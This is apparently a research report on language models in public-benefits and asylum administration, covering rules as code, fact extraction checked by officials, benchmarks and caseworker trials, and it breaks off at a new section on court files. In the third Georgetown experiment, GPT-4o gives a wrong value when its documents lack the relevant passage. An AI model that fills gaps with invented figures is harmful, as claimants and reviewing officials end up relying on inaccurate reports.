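An agency can limit a language model to reading the case file, which ordinary software does badly. The model extracts the facts and an official confirms them. A program then applies the legal rules to the confirmed facts, and the explanation lists each rule it applied. Legal rules written as a program are usually called rules as code, and they return the same result for the same facts.

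This design makes past decisions much easier to repeat, because an auditor can rerun the program on the confirmed facts. The agency has to keep those facts and the version of the rules it used, but not the model, its seed or the server details.

### The overtime claim, step by step

Suppose the worker who quit over unpaid overtime files her claim in November 2026:

1. The model reads the wage record, her letter and the employer's reply, and fills in a form. Beside each entry it gives the page and the words it relied on.
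2. An official compares each entry with its source, then confirms or corrects it.
3. The program applies the rules to the confirmed entries.
4. The program writes the explanation from its own log of the rules and facts it used.

The earnings test is easy to code. States typically count wages from the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026). For a claim filed in November 2026, that means July 2025 to June 2026. If a state allows a different period for people who earned too little in that one, the program can check it next.

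| Entry on the form | Source | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the period: $3,100 | Wage record | Compares them with $2,500: test met |
| She quit | Both accounts | Applies the rules on quitting |
| Reason: unpaid overtime | Her letter | Selects the rules on unpaid wages |
| Employer owed the wages | She says yes, the employer says it never approved the hours | Waits for an official to decide |
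| Missed payments: 3, with dates | Her letter and pay slips | Rules out the "one late payment" exclusion |
| Employer willfully refused to pay: no | Employer's reply | Rules out the shorter route to good cause |

Even if the official finds that the employer did owe her the money, the program still can't finish, because California's test requires the employer to have failed "repeatedly" to pay and sets no number. An official could probably decide easily that three missed payments in two months count as repeated, but a program can only compare three with a threshold someone has given it. Without one, it should return "undecided" and pass the confirmed facts to an official.

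Her letter would then give two kinds of reasons. The reasons about her earnings are certain to be the real ones, because the program's log records the steps that produced the result. The reasons about good cause come from the official, and an auditor has to assess them as they would in any other case.

The design assumes that reading and deciding are separate tasks. Gianola and Zerva (2025) treat this as an open question in *Compliance Checking for Public Administration Processes using Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs*, which discusses a similar system that would check technical documents against official guidelines. The problem is that someone has to decide which facts matter before the model starts reading. If the form has no entry for an employer's promise to pay, the model will leave the promise out even if it reads the email correctly. "Good cause" has no complete list of relevant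 facts, so the form needs a space for other circumstances, and an official has to read what the model writes there.

Software can also check parts of the model's work. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a tool for tracing who owns companies, in which a small model had to cite the lines it relied on and code verified the citations. The tool got all 14 test cases right, though the developers had not set aside separate cases for the test. In another test from the same source, a small model filled slots in public warnings that code had already laid out, and the official term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 warnings. When the model translated the warnings freely, the figure was 45%. An agency that wants friendlier letters should let the program insert the facts and rules, and let the model write only the text around them.

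### How often are all the facts right?

If a model gets each fact right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* facts right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 97% per fact, it gets all six facts right in 83% of files (0.97⁶). In an office with 10,000 claims, about 1,670 files would contain at least one wrong fact.

| Accuracy per fact | 6 facts | 12 facts | 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
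| 90% | 53% | 28% | 12% |
| 97% | 83% | 69% | 54% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The 97% is an assumption, and real models may do worse. In the Structured Output Benchmark, the best score for text was 83% of values correct. At that rate, all six facts would be right in 33% of files. In another test in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a small model found 76.4% of the details it had to remove from 537 court decisions, and a larger one found 89.4%. Those tasks may be harder than filling in six well-defined entries, so an agency has to measure accuracy on its own files.

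Errors may also not be independent. One badly scanned letter could spoil several entries at once, which would leave more of the other files free of errors. At 97% accuracy per fact, the share of fully correct files is between 82%, if no file contains two errors, and 97%, if errors always occur together. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case.

Some wrong facts don't change the result. The worker still passes the test if the model records earnings of $3,200 instead of $3,100, but she loses if it records one missed payment instead of three.

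Accuracy depends heavily on the official's check. If officials caught half of the errors, all six facts would be right in 91% of files. If they caught four in five, that would rise to 96%. They will probably catch fewer omissions than wrong entries.

### Writing and testing coded rules

Programmers have written statutes as code for forty years. *Confidently Wrong* recounts how Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program in 1986. Governments became interested much later. New Zealand began its Better Rules program in 2018, Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year, and France's public finance administration has coded parts of the country's tax law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), most such work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on rules such as benefit eligibility and tax calculation.

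France uses Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed for statutes. Laws tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions, and Catala code has the same structure. Each piece of code sits beside the text it implements, so a lawyer can check one against the other. *Catala* (2021) describes a test that implemented French family benefits in 83 definitions and rules. These include an exception to the income cap for families with a single child in overseas territories. The results matched those of the government's official simulator.

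This is good evidence that the program does what the simulator does, but weaker evidence that either applies the law correctly, since both could misread it in the same way. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviewed tests of coded law and found that nearly all of them use this kind of reference, such as an agency's own code, a calculator or an answer key that the researchers wrote. None compared coded rules with independent records of real outcomes as the law changed. Tests against such references can still be useful. The French test, for example, also exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another system of coded rules.

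*benefits-as-code*, a project on US federal benefits, has the same strength and weakness. It is the public repository for a paper submitted to the EAAMO 2026 conference on fairness in algorithms. Its author, jcatster7, wrote 199 test cases for six programs, including SNAP (food assistance) and Medicaid (public health insurance). Two separate implementations of the rules, one in Rust and one in Python, gave the same answer in all 199 cases, to the cent. This agreement makes a programming error less likely. But both implementations come from the same project, so if its developers misunderstood a regulation, both would give the same wrong answer.

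The repository also shows why an agency has to record which version of the rules it used. When the project replaced the 2025 figures with the 2026 ones, 33 of the 199 results changed. In three cases the person's eligibility changed, and in the other 30 only the amounts did. An auditor who reran an old claim with the current rules could wrongly conclude that the original decision was a mistake.

In the United States, outsiders can rarely check an agency's code. As of March 2025, no US government agency had published its eligibility code as open source. *Rapid implementation of policy as code* (2020), by 18F, then a US government technology team, notes that states, nonprofits and legal aid groups had each coded SNAP rules separately, although the rules share a federal core.

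### Can a language model write the code?

Coding a statute by hand is slow, so several groups have tested whether a language model can do it. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Kennan, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments that Georgetown University ran between June 2024 and February 2025 on SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states.

The first two experiments tested whether models could state the rules. In the first, the researchers supplied no policy documents, although two of the three models could search the web. When asked for all of a state's eligibility conditions, the models averaged only 2.0 out of 5 for completeness. In the second, the researchers gave GPT-4o the relevant state's policy manual. Its answers were mostly accurate, averaging at least 4.1 out of 5 in every state, but completeness still averaged only 1.7 to 3.2. In one answer about Georgia, the model listed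 being aged 53 to 59 as a condition for food assistance, apparently because it had found a passage about work requirements.

In the third experiment, the researchers wrote a template of the rules that every state has, such as an income limit for each household size, and GPT-4o filled in the values. Without policy documents, it got none of the income or asset limits right in any of the three states tested. With the documents, it got nearly everything right. One exception was how long approval lasts in Georgia before a household must reapply. The document collection lacked the relevant passage, and the model gave a wrong value instead of reporting that the information was missing.

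The fourth experiment had GPT-4o write a program to decide whether someone in Georgia has to register for work to receive SNAP. The researchers compared three ways of asking:

| Instructions | Result |
|---|---|
| A short request with the policy text | Incorrect results, and crashes because the code used a fact it had never collected |
| Detailed instructions with the policy text | The best version, but only partly correct |
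| Summary first, then an outline of the logic, then code | Incorrect logic, and the code did not run |

The researchers had expected the step-by-step method to do best, but each step lost details of the rules. The summary said that people aged 51 to 59 must register and left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline then exempted every caretaker, although Georgia's rule depends on whom they care for. The final code repeated the outline's errors.

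GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would be unlikely to write code that crashes for such a simple reason. The lost exemptions matter more. An agency would notice a crash on the first day, but a program that leaves out an exemption can still run normally, and the agency might not notice the error until someone appealed.

Later tests show the same gap between code that runs and code that is right. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that when Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger had GPT-4.1 translate French tax law into Catala, 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. This means the software could parse the code, not that the code stated the law correctly. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* gives examples of misreadings of law that would produce valid code. AI tools had to say whether states may deduct overpaid SNAP benefits from unemployment payments, and some of their errors came from applying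 a statute on child support deductions to SNAP.

Results are more encouraging when the rules are already in code and the model only has to translate the facts of a case. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) translated tax rules into logic programs in advance, showed the model similar cases already in formal form, and left the calculation to a solver. This greatly improved performance and brought the expected cost of a tax return, including penalties for mistakes, well below what people pay for one on average. The gain is relevant to benefits offices because an agency translates a rule once and can have lawyers check it, but has to translate facts for every claim.

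### Can a language model apply the rules itself?

An agency might not need coded rules if models could apply rules reliably. *Confidently Wrong*, published in July 2026, tested this on nested exceptions, in which one exception overrides another. For example, an invented unemployment rule might deny benefits to a worker who quits, unless her employer failed to pay her. That exception would not apply if the employer had paid the missing wages before she left.

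The study has a clear conflict of interest. Simpson, Kozak and Doake wrote it while working for Aethis, the company that built the rules engine they compare with the models. The engine answered all 225 test cases correctly, but only because the correct answers were defined by its own rules, so the models' results are more informative.

The cases covered two British immigration requirements, an invented law on certifying spacecraft and an invented construction insurance policy. Models did well on simple alternatives, answering all 43 cases about proving knowledge of English correctly. On the spacecraft law, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right in March 2026. The researchers ran the seven failures ten more times each and got no correct answers, so voting across repeated runs would not have corrected them. In these first tests, every mistake was a wrongful rejection.

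Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately lowered its accuracy from 90% to 65%. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose by 20.

A month later, most of the failures had disappeared. Opus 4.6, still under the same name, now got all but one of the spacecraft cases right, and GPT-5.4 went from 96.6% to 100% on the insurance policy with the same prompt. The vendors had not announced a new version, so an agency that had tested either model in March would have had no notice that its results were out of date. These changes were improvements, but the next one might be for the worse.

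On a harder set of 20 insurance cases, GPT-5.4 matched the engine's perfect score in one configuration, while the three other model setups all failed on the same case. The best outside evidence for the engine is a test on 949 cases from LegalBench, a set of legal tasks that other researchers wrote. The engine was significantly more accurate than each of three models, and it beat Anthropic's models by up to 41 percentage points on tasks with several conditions. Much of its lead over GPT-5.4 arose because that model was sensitive to how the prompt was formatted. The study therefore supports using coded rules for complicated exceptions, but its figures for particular models were already changing while the researchers collected them.

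The *benefits-as-code* project makes a similar comparison on real US programs. It tested three small language models on its 199 cases under four conditions, with three wordings and three random seeds each, producing 21,492 answers. Some conditions gave the models a summary of the rules, and a further test quoted the federal regulations word for word. The repository holds every answer and the scoring code, but its summary gives no accuracy figures for the models. Even with those figures, results from small models would be weak evidence about the largest ones. Another limitation is that the answer key comes from the project's own rule programs. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, which tests how well models estimate household taxes and benefits without tools, likewise takes its correct answers from software that PolicyEngine builds.

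*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, is a larger test with current models, but it measures how well they advise claimants, not how well they make decisions about them. Vals AI wrote 459 situations in which someone needs advice about SNAP, such as whether to report a cut in working hours. Policy experts checked the criteria for a good answer. As of October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. In June, the best score on an earlier version was 71.7%.

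Newer models sometimes score lower than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, below Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.3%, slightly below the older GPT 5.5. An agency that switches to a newer model should therefore repeat its tests on benefits questions, even if the new model is better at most other things.

Models often failed on questions about local procedure that don't affect whether someone qualifies, such as how to reschedule a missed interview, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't mean that a model would wrongly deny a quarter of claims. But models were also less accurate when an answer depended on several interacting rules, such as who counts as part of the household, which expenses to deduct and the state's income limit. Benefits decisions often depend on the same combination of rules.

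The most useful result for an agency is that the models' main problem was often not knowing enough about the person. In Vals AI's original study of 12 models, the average score was 28.2% when the model had to answer immediately. Web search raised it to 32.7%, letting the model ask follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%, and the two together raised it to 58.4%.

Coded rules can also help choose what to ask, because a program can identify which fact it still needs. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) tested a system that turns eligibility rules into code and uses the gaps in the data to choose the next question. The task was to determine which of several overlapping benefits a person could get. On a scale that penalizes both missed benefits and wrong ones, GPT-4o scored 35.7 out of 100 by itself and 55.6 with the code guiding its questions. The higher score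 is still far too low for real decisions, but it suggests that coded rules are useful for gathering facts as well as for making the decision.

### Checking the explanation against the statute

Coded rules can also check letters that an agency has already sent, whether a person or a program wrote them. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a system for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A language model turns the state's CalFresh manual into formal conditions, each linked to the provision it came from. A second set of statements records the letter's claims and the facts of the case. A solver then checks whether the conditions and statements can all be true at once.

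If the statements can't all be true, the solver finds the smallest group that conflicts and identifies the provisions involved. Suppose a letter refuses a claim because the worker earned too little, but the facts include earnings of $3,100 and the minimum is $2,500. The stated reason conflicts with the earnings and the minimum, so the system would point an appeal judge to the earnings rule. This result means only that the letter fails to justify the decision, since the worker might still lose for lack of good cause.

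Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the system on 50 appeals about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They report that it found violations of the rules in explanations that a reader might consider reasonable and complete. Because every case came from an appeal, the results can't show how often letters contain such violations. The researchers also had no access to the original case files, so they used software to reconstruct the letters and facts from published appeal decisions.

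An official still has to confirm the facts, because a letter that repeats a misread fact will agree with the record and pass the check. A letter can also pass if it gives a legally sound reason that played no part in the decision. The system is best at finding letters that would be invalid even if every recorded fact were true. An agency could use it to look for such letters among thousands before sending them.

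### A probability instead of a yes or no

A coded rule needs definite facts, but the evidence in a benefits file is often doubtful. To address this, Leonelli proposed in June 2026 putting a network of explicit probabilities between the language model and the decision. The model's reading would enter the network as evidence of a given strength rather than as an established fact.

As a simplified example, suppose that in half of all claims like the worker's, the employer really did fail repeatedly to pay, and that a letter like hers is four times as likely if the employer failed to pay as if it did not. The letter then raises the probability that her account is true from .50 to .80. If the employer's reply is half as likely when her account is true, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the probability falls to .67. The same inputs would always give the same result.

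The network would also check whether the model's entries are consistent with one another and, if they aren't, make the model read the file again. Only the parts of the network relevant to a claim would be active. The model's first reading can't determine which parts those are, because a misreading could switch off the fact that would have revealed the mistake. Leonelli would therefore always include basic facts such as employment status, income, residency and contributions.

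The proposal is a design without test results, and Leonelli lists several unsolved problems. One is when to stop sending the model back to reread, because a model that has to continue until its entries are consistent might eventually give consistent entries that are false. Another is how to turn a sentence in a letter into a probability. An agency is unlikely to have data to support a figure like the "four times as likely" in the example.

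Someone would also have to decide whether .67 is enough to grant the claim. Leonelli is clear that such choices are not technical. An institution with the proper authority would have to approve any change to the network's structure.

### Who decides what "repeatedly" means?

One objection to rules as code is that programmers end up making law. If a programmer defines "repeatedly" as at least two missed payments within six months, a worker whose employer missed two payments seven months apart will lose her claim. No legislature or agency head chose that cutoff, and she may never learn that it exists. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) points out that the automated version becomes the policy most people experience. An agency normally has to publish a new rule and invite comments before the rule can bind the public, but code can bypass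 that procedure without anyone intending it.

Supporters of coding can reply that agencies already turn vague terms into numbers, such as California's 20% threshold for some pay cuts. They can add that officials develop their own unwritten rules of thumb, which are harder to challenge than a number a lawyer can find in the code. This reply works well for a number that the agency has openly adopted, as California did, but poorly for one that a programmer chose because the program would not run without it.

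Software can help find some of these choices. *Closing the Loop* proposes an extension of Catala that returns a definite answer, a conflict between rules, or no answer because no rule applies. A conflict would signal that a person has to interpret the statute, but only where the programmer has kept the statute's vagueness in the code. If the programmer has already defined "repeatedly" as two payments in six months, the program will return a definite answer and no warning.

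The opposite approach is to let the language model decide whether the failure was repeated and pass its answer to the program. This avoids a fixed cutoff and lets the model consider circumstances nobody anticipated. But it also brings back the variation that coded rules were supposed to remove, because the program would deny the claim whenever the model happened to answer "no". The model would also be setting a standard without authority, and nobody could read that standard as they could a coded rule.

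It would be safer to code only the rules that the law or a published policy has already settled, such as California's rules on a single late payment and on a willful refusal to pay. Cases that fall between such rules would go to an official, along with the confirmed facts, because officials have the authority to decide them, even though they disagree too.

How much work this saves depends on how many claims fall in between. An agency can estimate that from closed files, along with how a fixed number would change its decisions. If officials had granted nearly every claim with two missed payments in six months and refused nearly all the others, that definition would mostly record existing practice. If they had granted only 60% of the claims that met it, the definition would be a new policy, and the agency should adopt it as policy before anyone codes it.

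## Trials with caseworkers: does human review supply the missing check?

People often defend the use of language models in government by arguing that the models' faults matter little as long as a trained official makes the decision. On this view, the output may vary between runs, and nobody may know why the model wrote what it did, but a competent official reads it, corrects the mistakes and takes responsibility for the result.

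The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, takes this position on two tools it uses in asylum cases. In *Asylum* (2026), Norris, the minister then responsible, told Parliament that officials cannot use the department's summary tool to decide a claim. In October 2026 a spokesperson repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

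Human review works as a check only if officials notice wrong outputs and override them. Several recent studies have examined caseworkers who use language models, but most measured something else, such as time saved.

### Earlier evidence on deference

Researchers have found both excessive trust in a machine's advice, called automation bias, and excessive distrust, called algorithmic aversion. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which software engineers with an AI assistant wrote code with more security flaws and were more confident that their code was secure. But *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* cites field studies in which child welfare workers knew the limits of their risk-scoring tools and overrode recommendations they thought were wrong.

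Some of those workers instead changed the information they entered so that the tool would give a different score. This may have protected families, but it is bad for an audit, because a replay would reproduce the score from information that workers had entered only to get that score.

Whether people benefit from advice seems to depend on how well they can judge it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI tool made people more accurate only if they had a realistic idea of how well it performed. The paper also notes that people and AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone.

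### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labor department on a tool for unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why the worker left, an adjudicator often has to send one or both further questions, and the exchange can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep their own lists of stock questions, which they copy and edit.

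The tool used two small Llama models that the researchers had retrained on past claims. The first model suggested topics to ask about. The adjudicator picked some of them or typed other instructions, and the second model drafted the questions. For the worker who quit over unpaid overtime, the tool might have suggested asking about the employer's statement that it never approved the hours, then drafted a question about who knew she was working late. The adjudicator could edit, delete or add questions, and the tool never proposed a decision.

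Eight adjudicators worked on 200 closed claims in which the worker had quit. Each handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and the researchers chose the starting condition at random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts, 12 fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

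Six members of the department's quality staff and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the department had sent when the claim was open, or an unedited draft from a model.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 4 seconds shorter with the tool, which could easily be chance |
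| Share of claims with follow-up questions | 87% with and without the tool |
| Questions per follow-up | 4.3 with the tool, 3.8 without |
| Quality with and without the tool | No clear preference in 750 comparisons |
| Model alone against the questions originally sent | Reviewers preferred the model in 54% and the original in 31% of 90 comparisons |
| Unaided adjudicators against the questions originally sent | Reviewers preferred the new draft in 56% and the original in 26% of 105 comparisons |

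Without any help, the adjudicators improved on the department's past work by at least as much as the model did. If the department had compared the model only with that past work, it would have missed this and seen the model as an improvement. The adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, since managers helped choose them. They also had no backlog, worked with a clearer screen and knew that researchers were studying them. An agency that only compares results before and after introducing a tool can easily credit the tool with gains like these.

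All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved time. It seemed to speed up claims that were already quick, but on complicated ones they spent the time they had gained on editing.

The trial also gave some sign that the tool could reduce differences between adjudicators. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Without the tool, their drafts were clearly weaker than their colleagues', and with it the gap disappeared. This would be valuable in an office where a claimant's chances depend on who gets the file. However, the finding is based on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers, and it concerns the quality of questions rather than decisions. A trial with newly hired staff would be a better test.

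The adjudicators improved the model's drafts, which is the most encouraging result for human review. They used a draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded one completely. In 202 comparisons, the reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to unedited ones.

The conditions for editing were very good, though. The adjudicators could see the claim on the same screen and had no deadline, and a poor question is fairly easy to recognize. If they missed one, the likely result was another round of letters. Magesh and colleagues did not plant any errors or follow the claims to a decision, so the trial doesn't show how often an adjudicator would notice that a model had misread a fact.

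### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

Gosciak and colleagues did show people wrong suggestions. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food assistance, and gave each 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that quality auditors had found in real cases.

A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 participants also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45. The wrong suggestions were real outputs of GPT-4o or its smaller version, and benefits experts helped select the most plausible ones. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up.

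The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers got 57% with a chatbot that was 53–73% accurate, 73% with one that was 80–93% accurate, and 76% with one that was at least 96% accurate. The chatbot helped on average, but the gains began to level off once its accuracy reached about 80%. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots would have scored about 20 points higher if they had copied every suggestion.

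Wrong suggestions did a lot of harm that the averages don't show. The table covers the 35 questions on which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the study's results, shows how often a chatbot has to be right to do more good than harm. It has to be right more than (*n* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*) of the time, where *n*, *c* and *w* are the shares of answers caseworkers get right without a suggestion, with a correct one and with a wrong one.

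| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Even a poor chatbot helps caseworkers with hard questions, because they rarely know the answer anyway. On easy questions, the chatbot has to be right about 81% of the time to avoid making caseworkers less accurate. That figure is rough because only four of the questions were easy, but it suggests that a tool that helps generalists could harm the work of specialists, such as officials who decide one kind of claim all day.

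The caseworkers had almost no sense of how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy had a correlation of 0.04 with its real accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and the rate was about the same whether the chatbot was good or bad. This explains why they accepted many wrong suggestions and rejected many correct ones. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better.

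These results matter for the design in which a model extracts facts and an official confirms them. At the accuracy assumed earlier, 97% on each of six facts, 83% of files would be fully correct before review. If officials corrected wrong entries as often as these caseworkers answered correctly after a wrong suggestion, between 18.5% and 29.7% of the time, that share would rise only to 86–88%.

Officials should do better than that with the file in front of them. The caseworkers had no policy manual to consult, answered questions about programs many of them knew only moderately well, and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. About 37% also failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the analysis because caseworkers are often distracted in real life too, and the results without them were similar. The suggestions don't seem to have prompted any extra checking, since the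 median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

The problem is hard to fix by changing the chatbot's design. According to Gosciak and colleagues, earlier studies found little evidence that warnings about a tool's limits work, and warnings may make people distrust correct advice. Confidence scores may not help when people and models tend to make the same mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues think quoting the relevant policy word for word is more promising, but a quotation only helps if the caseworker has time to read it.

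### The asylum tools in live use

The Home Office piloted two tools on live cases from May to December 2024 and evaluated the pilots in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One tool summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarizes information about conditions in the claimant's country.

Officials with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. This 32% saving implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Sampled decisions were of similar quality with and without the tools.

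However, specialists had checked every summary before officials could use it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The result on decision quality is therefore reassuring about summaries that someone has approved, but the pilot could not test whether officials would have caught the bad ones.

Only 26 of the 60 users answered the survey, and their views of the summaries were mixed. Of these, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in them. To keep the pilot simple, the designers left out references to where in the transcript each point came from, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

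None of the officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people may not notice such an influence, just as the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

All asylum caseworkers were given the summary tool in April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a critical report by the British campaign group Open Rights Group. Specialists now check only a sample of the summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from freedom of information responses that they had checked 203, of which 139 passed and 45 failed, with the other 19 unexplained. The 22% failure rate is more than twice the pilot's 9%, but the two may not be comparable because the criteria or the choice of cases may have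 changed.

The current criteria could also miss omissions. According to Illingworth, a summary fails if the specialists find it useless for getting an overview of the case or score it low for factual consistency. They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on this alone does not make it fail.

The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has written. Illingworth uses the average caseload to estimate that it wrote about 70,000 in four months. At the pilot's error rate, around 6,300 would be flawed, yet in four months caseworkers sent only seven reports to the inbox for problems. Some may have noticed errors and relied on the transcript instead, without reporting them. The gap is still so large that the Home Office shouldn't assume its caseworkers are finding most of the flaws.

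Ministers reply that caseworkers must read all the evidence anyway. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. But officials may have read the whole transcript, only faster because they already knew the outline, and some users did describe the summaries as a refresher. The published evaluation doesn't report which pages officials read, so it can't show which explanation is right.

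### Review is hardest in the longest cases

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* gives a reason to worry especially about complicated files. The study used a small Llama model to read 6,031 case notes about 100 families at a Canadian child welfare agency. The model classified each note by whether the family was making progress on, or at least working on, a task in its service plan, such as attending treatment. One researcher labeled all the notes by hand and consulted two colleagues from the agency about the doubtful ones.

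The model agreed with the human labels on 80% of notes in the shortest cases but only about 73% in the longer ones. Most of the additional errors were notes that the model wrongly labeled as relevant to the plan. It made this error on 27% of the notes the researcher had labeled irrelevant in the shortest cases, and on 47% in cases lasting 233 to 387 days. A supervisor who used these labels to look for stalled cases could therefore overlook some of the families who most needed attention.

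A better model would probably avoid some of these mistakes, such as failing to connect a hospital's acronym with a mental health goal. Other notes had no clear answer. In one family, the plan was for the separated parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up arranging the children's visits between them. The agency's staff saw reasons both for and against counting this as part of the plan. In such a case, a reviewer has to decide what the plan meant before correcting the model.

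Checking the labels would also take a lot of reading. The longest cases had an average of 124 notes of about 240 words each, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 30,000 words per family. The study did not test whether caseworkers would do this, because none of them used the tool in their work.

### What each kind of study can show

Interviews reveal problems that these measurements would have missed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke to 39 social workers at 17 councils about AI tools that transcribe their conversations with clients. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many said the tools saved time, but their views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers take full responsibility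 for the tools. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that they could also face professional or legal consequences for errors in the notes.

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial on closed claims (Colorado) | Whether the tool itself changes time or quality | Behavior under a normal caseload, and the final decisions |
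| Randomized experiment with wrong suggestions (Gosciak and colleagues) | How often people accept bad advice | How they would do with the file and the rules at hand |
| Pilot evaluation (Home Office) | How the tool fits into a working office | Whether the tool caused the differences, and whether staff catch errors |
| Comparison with human labels (child welfare) | Where the model goes wrong | Whether anyone would notice |
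| Interviews (social workers) | How staff understand their role, and problems nobody expected | How common errors are |

The Colorado result on time is more trustworthy than the Home Office's, mainly because the Colorado trial used random assignment. The Home Office chose available offices, relied on officials' own logs and did not report assigning people at random. Its officials may have saved more time because language models are better suited to summarizing long transcripts than to drafting questions, or because the groups differed. But the Home Office evaluation covered hundreds of live cases, while the Colorado trial had eight volunteers working on closed claims, so it can't show how people work when a backlog builds up.

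### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

An official needs to see the worker's letter to catch a misread fact in the overtime claim, such as one missed payment recorded instead of three. Ideally, the letter opens at the sentence about the missed paychecks. A link to the source of each entry won't reveal an omission, so the official also has to look through the parts of the file that the model did not cite.

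Reading transcripts in full takes time, which is what agencies hope to save. At the pilot's 9% error rate, an official would have to spend 13 hours reading about 11 interview transcripts to find one flawed summary. The tool saves about four hours on those 11 cases. If managers fill those hours with more cases, they take away time that officials could have used to find the error.

The official must also be free to disagree, which is part of what European data protection authorities mean by real human review. In Colorado, adjudicators edited drafts freely because editing was part of the task. But if officials have to explain every departure from a draft decision to a supervisor and can accept the draft without comment, accepting is easier even for those with doubts. An agency could ask for a short reason whether the official accepts or changes the draft, and it should not hold staff responsible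 for outputs they have no time to check.

Even a careful official with all of this can't tell from one draft that another run would have reached the opposite conclusion, so the model's instability can carry over into the decision.

To prevent this, officials could record their own view of the disputed point before they open the draft. Doing so would use up much of the time saved, so an agency might require it only for denials that depend on an open-textured term such as "good cause". None of these studies tested having officials record their view first.

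An agency can measure how well its officials review drafts by planting errors, including omissions, in drafts for closed files and counting how many the officials catch. With 200 planted errors, the result would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The officials should review these drafts at their usual pace and with their usual caseload, because people with extra time will probably catch more.

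## Court files and public registers: what deployed systems reveal

Court files show how agencies behave when they do not expect anyone to look, unlike experiments, in which researchers control the files and watch what officials do. One of the most detailed accounts of a government using a language model comes from a lawsuit over American humanities grants.

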